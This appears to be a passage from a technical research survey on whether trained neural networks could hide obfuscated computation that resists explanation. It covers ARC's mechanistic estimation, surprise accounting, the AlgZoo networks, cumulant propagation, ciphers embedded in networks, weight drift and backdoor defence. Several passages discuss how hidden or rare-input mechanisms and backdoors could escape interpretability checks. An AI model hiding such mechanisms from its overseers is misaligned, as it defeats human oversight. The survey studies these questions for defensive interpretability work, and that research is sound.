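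Explanations also improve largely by getting longer. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph to different sizes. Its completeness score was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, 0.83 with 137 and 0.87 with 236. Stricter tests also lengthen explanations, as when the six parts behind "her" became 150. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is great complexity, even in simple contexts.

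The evidence so far fits a mixture of explainable and irreducible computation better than it fits obfuscation. Researchers keep finding meaningful intermediate representations, such as those of Texas or an open bracket, and changing them usually has the expected effect. But each behaviour also seems to involve many small contributions that nobody has managed to summarise. Some of these may encode arbitrary facts about language that any account would have to list, and others may appear because researchers are describing the model in the wrong units. Current measures can't distinguish these possibilities, and they would also miss an obfuscated component that affected only a few rare inputs.

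## Tiny networks that still lack a complete explanation

Language models have so many weights that researchers struggle to say how much of a model they have explained. Some trained networks have few enough weights to print on one page, yet even these can be hard to explain completely. The difficulty depends on what counts as a complete explanation, and the strictest standard in use comes from ARC.

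### Explanations that predict a number

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks with an accompanying essay. The essay defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning a prediction deduced from the weights without running the network on sampled inputs. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, estimating its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights already counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one.

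ARC compares such estimates with random sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the typical error of this method is

√(p(1 − p)/N),

or about 0.7 percentage points for a network that is 95% accurate and a sample of 1,000. Sampling works whether or not anyone understands the network. A mechanistic estimate matches it by getting at least as close to the truth with the same amount of computation.

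Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a rare event happens. ARC gives the example of an alarm that goes off only when three conditions hold. Suppose an analyst can tell from the structure that the conditions are independent, and finds from about three million samples that each holds once in a million inputs. The analyst can then multiply the three probabilities and conclude that the alarm goes off about once in 10^18 inputs. Measuring that rate directly would take about 10^18 samples.

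A mechanistic estimator may run a few inputs, but it may not assume that they are typical. Suppose an analysis of the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator then checks, out of 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because it has no explanation of why the other inputs would behave like those 100. It could return 1 only with an explanation of why the output is always 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on examples like this one.

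ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do as well as sampling if they have the right advice. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ. Here c is a part of the input that sets the question, and x is the random part to average over. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that for every error tolerance ε

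E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

and G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network. The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from sampling 1/ε² inputs, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples. The purpose of c is to prevent cheating. If there were only one question, π could simply contain the answer, but a short π can't list the answers to a vast number of questions.

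The principle is that a good explanation exists for any network, not that anyone can find it. An obfuscated network could therefore satisfy the principle.

ARC had also hoped that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents estimators that do so for several problems, including estimating the share of solutions to a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to this stronger conjecture. The original principle still stands because it requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

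### Counting surprise

ARC's second measure, surprise accounting, is harder to satisfy. An event with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin carry ten bits. For an explanation of some fact about a network, ARC adds up two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first amount increases whenever the explanation relies on something that happens to be true, such as a weight being positive when it could equally well have been negative. The second is large if the fact would still be unlikely given the explanation.

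The Boolean circuit described earlier, which outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs, shows how the two trade off. The total is 256 bits with no explanation and 23 bits with the full one, and partial explanations fall in between. ARC points out that noticing that the last gate is an OR takes only 1 bit and helps considerably, because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. The total is then 1 + 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits.

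ARC considers a network fully understood when an explanation's total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes ten bits. Training selects weights much more strongly, and this selection is why the network performs better than chance. An explanation with more surprise than the selection can account for is presumably incomplete.

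This standard allows for irreducible computation. A long list of random telephone numbers can fully explain a network that has memorised them, because the network took a lot of optimisation to produce.

### A network with ten weights

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks on short lists. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With each number x_t, the hidden state h changes according to the rule

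h_{t+1} = relu(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t), starting from h₀ = 0.

After the last number, the network computes a score for each position, W_oh h, and answers with the position that has the highest score.

The simplest case is a list of two numbers, where the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC worked out a set of weights by hand that does this perfectly:

W_hi = (+1, −1)

W_hh = (−1, +1 / +1, −1)

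W_oh = (+1, −1 / −1, +1)

The slash separates the rows of a matrix. On the input (3, 1), the first number produces 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into the hidden state (3, 0). At the next step, the first neuron receives −3 + 0 + 1 = −2 and the second receives 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so the hidden state becomes (0, 2). The scores are then −2 and 2, so the network correctly outputs the second position. On the input (1, 3), the hidden state is first (1, 0) and then (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network outputs the first position.

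These weights work for any two different numbers, including negative ones. Because relu(x₀) − relu(−x₀) is always x₀, the hidden state always ends as

(relu(x₁ − x₀), relu(x₀ − x₁)).

One neuron holds the difference between the two numbers if the second is larger, and the other holds it if the first is larger. The scores for the first and second positions are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number's position always gets the higher score.

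The trained version of this network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights, and it makes a mistake on about one input in 13,000. ARC could explain even this error rate. The difference between the trained network's two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the input falls in. In four of the regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore slightly off the diagonal x₀ = x₁, and the slivers between the two lines contain one input in 2π × 2,048, or about 13,000.

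This estimate takes a few arithmetic operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Its total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, and considers the network fully understood.

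### From 32 weights to 432

Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The next network ARC studied has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking similar regions separately. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC tested the method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the first network.

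That is the largest network in the collection for which ARC makes such a claim. The next one ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. Over ten steps, it allows up to 2^160 patterns of active and inactive neurons, far too many to check even if only a tiny fraction ever occur.

ARC therefore looked for features, as interpretability researchers do in larger networks, and found some. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit that tracks the largest number so far. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on it. The table shows the activations of these five neurons on a list that begins 3, 6, 2, 1, calculated with their weights rounded to whole numbers.

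| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum (or 0, if no number has been positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the overall maximum. The other two neurons measure how far it falls short of a maximum that leaves out one recent number. Neuron 6 leaves out the number before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out the 6, so the maximum is 3 and the latest number, 1, falls short by 2.

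Taking the maximum with one number left out helps find the second-largest number, because the result changes only when the largest is left out, and it then equals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

ARC could not extend the analysis to the whole trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have many substantial connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its hand-built version. The rounded weights are also only approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. So ARC cannot use these features to derive an estimate near 95.3%.

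It challenged readers to produce a complete explanation, and several posted partial accounts online. One reader found that a simple formula fits the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 well. The formula is linear in the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. Another reader found that the hidden state moves along a spiral from step to step, so that its angle indicates where in the list a number appeared. A correction about a quarter of the size helps distinguish lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. The same reader worked out which neurons are active at each step for every pair of positions. With that pattern fixed, ReLU has no further effect, and the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix.

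These accounts describe much of what the network does, but the patterns in them come mostly from running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to deduce them from the weights. The accounts also don't explain what causes the network's errors. When one reader set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its usual mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. An analysis of the simplified lists can't predict how often that happens.

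The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would regard an estimate that matches sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough. In June 2026, its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described estimation for trained networks as challenging, even when the networks are tiny.

### Proofs of accuracy

An older way to test an explanation is to use it in a mathematical proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which ARC supported. They trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy in different ways. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. In between, proofs that used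 more of the network's structure gave better guarantees for their length, so researchers who understand a network better can prove more in fewer steps.

The guarantees got weaker as the proofs got shorter, because a proof has to allow for the worst case wherever it skips details. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 point, but 100 incidental interactions between parts of the network each add or subtract 0.02. If their signs are unrelated, they typically shift the lead by about 0.2 in total, and the chance that they overturn the answer is less than one in a million. But a short proof that leaves out the signs has to allow for all 100 being negative. Together they would subtract 2 points, more than the lead, so the proof can't guarantee the correct answer.

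Wu, Jaburi and colleagues had a similar problem with the permutation networks described earlier, about half of which came with no guarantee.

ARC concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks and began estimating such errors instead of bounding them. For the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, ARC's estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs were. In the example above, an estimator would treat the 100 signs as unrelated unless someone pointed out a pattern.

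This assumption can be wrong, and in an obfuscated network nobody can find the pattern. Comparing the estimate with a sample would show that something was missing if the pattern affected the network's average behaviour. But if it affected only very rare inputs, the estimate and the sample could agree and both be wrong.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has had much more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multi-layer perceptrons with random weights, where the task is to predict each network's average output over random inputs. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and must predict the average for that network, not the average over all random networks.

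The first layer is easy to analyze. If the inputs are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 receives a sum that also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of relu(z) for such a sum is 5/√(2π), or about 2, and we can calculate this without running the network on any inputs.

Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are no longer independent. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer's activations with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution departs from a multi-dimensional bell curve, including dependencies that involve three or more neurons at once. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of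 the previous layer, up to a maximum order K, and ignores higher orders. The first-order cumulants of the last layer are the method's estimate of the network's mean output.

Ignoring the rest works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small and nearly unrelated contributions. The sums stay close to a bell curve, and the departures get smaller as the width n increases. For a fixed number of layers, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. They also proved that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, provided the required error is small enough. (The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU.)

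In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they became worse than sampling when K reached 4.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. One test was to estimate how often a network's output would exceed a high threshold. Cumulant propagation was typically within 30% of the right answer for events as rare as one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. A sample of that size would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

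### Why random weights can be easier

A random network has no special structure, so the assumption that its parts are unrelated is nearly correct. Training can make that assumption badly wrong. Suppose two neurons, a and b, are each +1 or −1 at random, and a third neuron always equals their product, c = ab. Any two of the three are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as those of three fully independent neurons. But relu(a + b + c − 2) is 1 when all three are +1 and 0 otherwise. All three are +1 one quarter of the time, compared with one eighth of the time if they were fully independent.

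Third-order cumulants would detect the dependence, but a network could just as easily use the product of four neurons, which only fifth-order cumulants would detect. A layer of 256 neurons has about 8.8 billion groups of five, and even more of the larger groups. In a random network, each of these high-order dependencies is typically tiny, so the estimator can ignore them all, but a trained network may depend on a few of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests giving the estimator advice about which dependencies to track. ARC hopes to collect this advice as the network trains.

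A network with random weights has nothing worth explaining, but its average behaviour can be easier to deduce than a trained network's. Regular structure that an analyst doesn't know about makes analysis harder than randomness does, which is another reason not to treat random-looking weights as a sign of obfuscation.

Part of AlgZoo's difficulty may have nothing to do with training, however, because ARC's trained and random networks also differ in architecture. The 432-weight network is recurrent and only 16 neurons wide, whereas the random networks were wide and not recurrent. ARC doesn't know how to match sampling for narrow random networks at high precision, and it expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random multi-layer perceptrons. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, as a computer applies the same rules, so complicated behaviour can arise in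 it by chance.

Depth also causes problems for methods like cumulant propagation. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, offered prizes for better estimates on random networks. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give cumulant propagation and similar methods a better chance.

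### Hard to find, or hard to satisfy?

ARC has not fully explained a network with 432 weights. This could be because training produces structure that is very hard to find, or because the standard for a full explanation is demanding and few people have tried to meet it.

There is a good case that the 432-weight network lacks a complete explanation because the standard is so strict. One run of the network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about three million, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. An explanation would have to predict the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points using the same amount of arithmetic, so it has to account for the network's mistakes as well as its method. In most interpretability research, the features ARC found in five of the 16 neurons would count as solid progress, even without a prediction of the error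 rate.

ARC says researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks compared with partly understanding very complex ones. Only a few people have studied this network, and some of them found new patterns in their spare time.

ARC's staff, visitors and collaborators spent longer on this family of networks than on any other in the collection. The neurons they explained had few connections, which made them the easiest, and progress slowed sharply on the rest.

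Researchers still lack a description of how the sixteen neurons work together. The theorems about how hard it is to find network circuits can't be the reason, because sixteen neurons have only 65,536 subsets, and a computer could test every one of them on a large sample of lists.

The partial results don't look much like an obfuscated program. Running maxima are meaningful intermediate quantities, and they are visible in the weights after simple rescaling. The rest of the network may be tangled simply because it has so few neurons. ARC's hand-built version needs 22, and the trained one has only 16, so it may have to share neurons between several quantities or compute rougher ones. Some of the error rate may also depend on the exact values of many weights, in which case that part would be irreducible.

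A small network isn't necessarily easy to explain. At 32 bits each, 432 weights take up 1,728 bytes, and programmers have written complete ciphers in less space. Even if a much shorter explanation of 200 bytes existed, nobody could find it by trying all 2^1600 strings of that length. Some very short mathematical rules also behave in ways that nobody can fully explain. The Collatz rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Every starting number that anyone has tried eventually leads to 1, but nobody had proved that all of them do when ARC used the problem as an example in 2024.

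Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, separates two bets behind ARC's programme. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising one they have met. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, to which he gives less than even odds. The historical record supports the second bet less strongly, since people mostly studied phenomena simple enough to discover by hand.

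ARC's hand-built network with 22 neurons can be used to distinguish between the two readings of AlgZoo. Its designers know what every neuron is for, but it gets about 1% of lists wrong. If researchers can't deduce that error rate as efficiently as sampling can measure it, their failure on the trained network is mainly a result of the standard. If they can, the trained network probably contains something they haven't found.

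## Whether training could produce an obfuscated program

Besides examining trained networks, researchers can start from the other end and ask whether training could produce an obfuscated network at all. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. A network can hold an obfuscated program in its weights.
2. Gradient descent can reach such weights.
3. Training tends to end there, even though a plain program would do the same job.
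4. Nobody can feasibly explain the network afterwards.

The worry depends on all four.

### Ciphers inside networks

A network can implement any Boolean circuit, including an obfuscated one. But it also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, such as 0.3 or −7, and these can reveal secrets hidden in the network. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that run ciphers such as AES, a standard method of encrypting data. An early version was public by February 2025, when Schneier on Security reprinted its abstract in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*.

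AES begins by combining each bit x of the message with a secret key bit k, using the operation XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can do this:

XOR(x, k) = relu(x − k) + relu(k − x).

Shamir, Gerault and colleagues explain in slides, also titled *Deep Neural Cryptography*, how an attacker can find k without seeing it. The attacker sets x to 0.1 and then to −0.1. If k is 0, the two neurons' outputs add up to 0.1 both times, so the encrypted message is the same. If k is 1, they add up to 0.9 and then 1.1, and the encrypted messages usually differ. Gerault and colleagues tested this kind of attack on the full 128-bit version of AES, and it succeeded every time.

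Gerault and colleagues also found a defence, which adds a few layers that round inputs near 0 or 1 to exactly those values and set the output to zero if any input is close to 0.5. They proved that real-valued inputs then reveal nothing about the key that ordinary bits wouldn't. The number of extra layers is fixed, and the number of extra neurons is proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

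In these attacks, the attacker can't see the key, but an interpretability researcher can read every weight. Anyone who had the obfuscated Boolean circuit could convert it into the network themselves, so real-valued inputs don't weaken the obfuscated program against that researcher, even without the defence. Adding error-correcting neurons doesn't weaken it for the same reason. So networks can hold obfuscated programs if the usual cryptographic assumptions are true.

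### What gradient descent can reach

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) proved in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* that online gradient descent, which updates the weights after every example, can carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

Their construction uses the weights as memory and the training examples as instructions. A weight of +1 means true, −1 means false, and 0 means that the bit hasn't been computed yet. In the simplest setting, the network is a linear classifier. When it receives an input x with a label y of +1 or −1, it follows the rule

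w ← w + yx if y(w · x) < 1, and otherwise w stays the same.

A single example can then work like an if-statement. Suppose the first weight holds a bit, stored as 1 for true and −1 for false, the second weight is still 0, and the next example is x = (−2, 1) with the label +1. If the weights are (1, 0), w · x is −2, so they become (−1, 1). If they are (−1, 0), w · x is 2 and nothing changes. The second weight is now 1 only if the first was 1 before the example.

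Chatziafratis and colleagues combine examples like this into longer routines that copy bits and compute logic gates. Training on the same examples repeatedly, in the same order, then applies a Boolean circuit to its own output again and again. The result also holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It implies that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always predict the fine details of how the weights will change.

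An obfuscator needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so in principle gradient descent could run one, but only if someone chose the training examples and their order for exactly that purpose. Even then, the obfuscated program would be stored in the weights as a string of bits, and the network wouldn't necessarily run it. The theorem rules out a general proof that gradient descent can't run an obfuscator, but it is weak evidence that training on text or photographs ever does so.

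Gradient descent also fails at some simple tasks. One is learning the parity of an unknown set S of input bits, which is +1 if an even number of those bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. With n input bits, there are 2^n possible sets. Someone who knows that the answers are parities can find S from slightly more than n random examples by solving a system of linear equations. Gradient descent usually can't, because the gradient contains almost no information about S.

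To see why, write f(x) for the network's output, χ_S(x) for the parity, and g(x) for the rate at which the output changes with some weight w. If the loss is the average squared error, the part of ∂L/∂w that depends on S is

−2 E[χ_S(x) g(x)].

Any two different parities are uncorrelated when the input bits are random, so the squares of E[χ_S(x) g(x)] over all 2^n sets S add up to exactly E[g(x)²]. For a typical set, the useful signal is therefore about 2^(−n/2) times the size of g, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ times the size of g with 100 bits. A gradient averaged over a million examples has a random error of about a thousandth of the size of g, so the signal is too small to detect.

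Parities of a few bits are easier to learn. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, so the signal can be about 1/140 of the size of g, and ordinary networks do learn such parities. Gradient descent can even learn large parities if the network is specially designed and the gradients are extremely accurate. Ciphers seem to be as hard as large parities. Shamir and colleagues report that people have repeatedly tried to train networks to imitate AES, but the networks memorised the training examples and failed on new ones.

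These failures suggest that training won't assemble an obfuscated program from scratch. Gradient descent makes progress when a partly built solution already lowers the loss. Half of an obfuscated program would probably be no better than random weights, because its intermediate bits are only useful once the rest is in place. It is more plausible that the network would learn a plain program first and further training would then tangle it. The loss depends only on the outputs, so tangling the program wouldn't raise the loss if the outputs stayed the same.

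### Plain programs against tangled ones

Size is an obstacle to this second route, because training would have to produce far more compact obfuscation than today's cryptographic constructions do.

Weight decay is another obstacle. In the disguised AND gate, the neurons h₁ and h₃ always cancel. Weight decay shrinks the weights of both neurons by the same proportion, so they still cancel. As long as the network's answers are right, the loss doesn't push the weights back up. If each step shrinks them by 0.1%, less than 0.005% of their original size is left after 10,000 steps.

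Some padding survives weight decay. Splitting a neuron into four copies, each with the original incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight halved, changes neither the output nor the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay therefore doesn't remove the copies, although an analyst can easily merge them. Weight decay also can't remove gates that the output depends on, because the loss would rise. But a program with many such gates generally needs more large weights than a plain one, so weight decay penalizes it more.

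A more general argument comes from the hypothesis, widespread among interpretability researchers, that deep learning works because it amounts to a practical search for simple programs that explain the data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of this search. It considers every program that fits the data and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can carry out this search, but gradient descent may do something similar. In the modular-addition experiments, for example, networks that had memorised the training answers later replaced them with a short general method.

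If training favors short programs, plain programs have a large advantage over longer obfuscated ones. But this is so far only a hypothesis, and nobody can explain how gradient descent, which makes small local changes, would find short programs in general.

One plain program can have an enormous number of tangled versions, so training could drift towards tangled programs simply because there are so many of them. However, each version may take up very little of the space of possible weights. Suppose that every weight a program relies on has to be right to within 1% of its range, and that all the other weights can take any value. A plain program that relies on ten weights then takes up 10⁻²⁰ of the space, while a tangled version that relies on 100 weights takes up 10⁻²⁰⁰. The tangled versions would fill more of the space only if each plain program had more than 10¹⁸⁰ of them.

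Nobody has made this count for real networks. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) discusses a theory that suggests the same conclusion as the example. According to this theory, solutions that leave the weights more freedom lie in broader regions of low loss and tend to be more general algorithms. The paper notes that the theory applies directly only to the very best solutions, so it must be extended to cover real networks. It also describes this freedom as a central problem for reverse engineering, because many different sets of weights implement the same function.

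### Drift among equally good weights

The best argument for accidental obfuscation combines this freedom with the random noise in training. Local mixing is meant to hide a program by rewriting it in many small, random steps, which Canetti and colleagues compare to heating a circuit until its structure is as disordered as its function allows. Training also makes many small, partly random changes. Once a network performs well, some of these changes barely affect the loss, so the weights might wander similarly.

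*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines directions in which the weights can move with almost no change in the training loss. Training exerts almost no force along these directions, so gradient noise makes the weights drift. Their average squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) compares the total distance each weight of a small network travelled during training with its final distance from its starting point. A weight that moved at random would travel a long way but end up close to where it began. The paper finds no such weights and concludes that simple random drift is unlikely to explain how the weights moved.

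*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) follows OpenCoder, a language model for code, through training. The model's behaviour stabilised while the neurons responsible for it kept changing, which is roughly what mixing would look like. But the weights in the one layer measured didn't move freely. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training, they moved 0.65 times as far as they would have if every step had been independent. Late in training, the figure was 0.30. The weights seemed to be moving within a shrinking region.

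*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) shows that gradient noise can also pull a network towards simpler versions of itself, in which some neurons vanish or become copies of others, and that more noise can strengthen this effect. Local mixing has no such tendency, since its first stage adds redundant gates.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether drift makes a network harder to explain. The closest evidence is in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which compares networks from separate training runs. Their weights differ, but each network has a small set of directions, called a core, that carries out the computation in the same way. The cores were most compact just after grokking and then grew as weight decay spread the computation over more directions, so continued training can make a network less tidy. But the cores remained recognisable from run to run,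 which one wouldn't expect if drift hid the algorithm.

Researchers could test the idea on modular addition, since they know how to find the algorithm that networks learn for it. They could keep training networks, with and without weight decay, long after the networks had learned the task, and repeat the analysis at intervals. If drift works like local mixing, the networks would keep giving the right answers while the algorithm's sines and cosines became harder to find.

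### Finding the explanation during training

Even if training did produce obfuscated programs, researchers might still be able to explain them. Christiano accepts that some obfuscated circuits have no explanation that anyone could find from the gates alone. But he argues that whatever process found the circuit, such as gradient descent, could find its de-obfuscation just as easily.

This reply is especially strong against drift. Local mixing protects a program only from people who haven't seen the list of rewrites, because anyone with the list can undo them one at a time. A company that trains a network can keep the equivalent of that list by saving the weights at regular intervals, or by saving the data and the random choices so it can run the training again. Researchers could then explain the network at the point where it had learned a plain program, and update the explanation as the weights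 drifted.

ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle makes a similar idea more precise. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, T(s). ARC conjectures that every T has an explaining algorithm E, which takes at most a constant factor longer than T and turns the same seed into an explanation, E(s). Mechanistic estimates that use this explanation must match sampling on average over the seeds. Because E receives the same seed as T, it can follow the entire training run and recover any secret key that T generates from the seed. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

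Under the conjecture, each T has its own E, which may have facts built into it. Suppose T only prints a network that someone obfuscated years ago. Then E can print the original program, so the conjecture holds, but this doesn't help a researcher who has to write E without knowing the original. In practice, researchers need a single method that works for gradient descent on real data.

In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on a simple case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the output weights. ARC believed that E could collect the information it needed during training, but hadn't yet found an efficient way to turn that information into an estimate.

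In an earlier post, ARC described why an explainer might be able to keep up with training. It began with the hope that an explanation never needs to be longer than the network. If so, a random search for the explanation would take no longer than a random search for the network. The same would be true of a search that improves the network through small random changes, as long as each change to the network required only an equally small change to the explanation. ARC thought it very plausible that the argument would extend to gradient descent.

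The Game of Life is a counterexample to this hope about length. It is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step, depending on their eight neighbours. Its rules fit into about 200 bits, but some regularities in the grid come from particular patterns, such as the glider, a group of five cells that travels diagonally. ARC points out that explaining a regularity might require a pattern of 250 cells, which can take more bits to describe than the rules. An explainer that used only as much effort as it took to learn the rules might never find such a pattern.

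ARC answered that a pattern can cause a strong regularity in a random grid only if it often appears there by chance. An explainer could therefore look for gliders by trying out random cells. With as much computation as the network uses to simulate such cells, it should find gliders about as quickly as they appear. This led ARC to hope instead that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the network and running it. ARC admitted that it had neither a strong argument for this in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

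Primality testing is an example of where the hope might fail. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random number a below n and dividing aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Primes always pass, but a few other numbers also pass for every choice of a. For example, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 always passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than each factor, all divide 560. People knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first found an efficient way to tell these exceptions from primes.

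Training might also find a program that gives the same output for two different reasons, without making it easier to tell which reason applies. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano gave about a 20% chance that such reasons can always be distinguished efficiently, in a sense strong enough for ARC's purposes. His reply to the problem of obfuscation is therefore more convincing as a way to undo obfuscation than as a guarantee that researchers can explain everything a network does.

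*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) offers some theoretical support. It uses obfuscation to prove an impossibility result for general Boolean circuits, and shows that this result does not apply to efficiently learnable classes of functions.

### Reasons hidden behind a secret key

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who worked at ARC for about three months, objects that a true reason can be hidden behind a secret key. His example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A program that uses it can have a surprising property for a good reason, but nobody can check or even guess the reason without the key. He expects any sufficiently ambitious claim that everything happens for a reason to fail because of cryptography or the limits of mathematical proof. He still thinks the question is worth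 studying, because people often solve realistic cases of problems that are hopeless in general.

If a trained network had a key, it could come from the random choices in training, which the company could record. It could also come from the data, as in the earlier example of telephone numbers generated from a secret seed. Gradient descent has no feasible way to find that seed, so the network can only memorise the numbers as a list, and the secret is in the data rather than the network.

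The objection would be more serious if the training data contained a complete obfuscated program and the network learned to copy it, but then training would only have reproduced the work of whoever put it there.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The optimism of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) rests on a more general belief that surprising mathematical facts have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar informal principle, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. A trained network is surprising because its loss is far lower than a random network's. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the belief into a precise conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

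Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a piece of advice π, such that

- if C has property P, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

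Property P is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The first 2n bits of the input are free, so 2^(2n) inputs end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2^−n of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ (e^(−2^−n))^(2^(2n)) = e^(−2^n).

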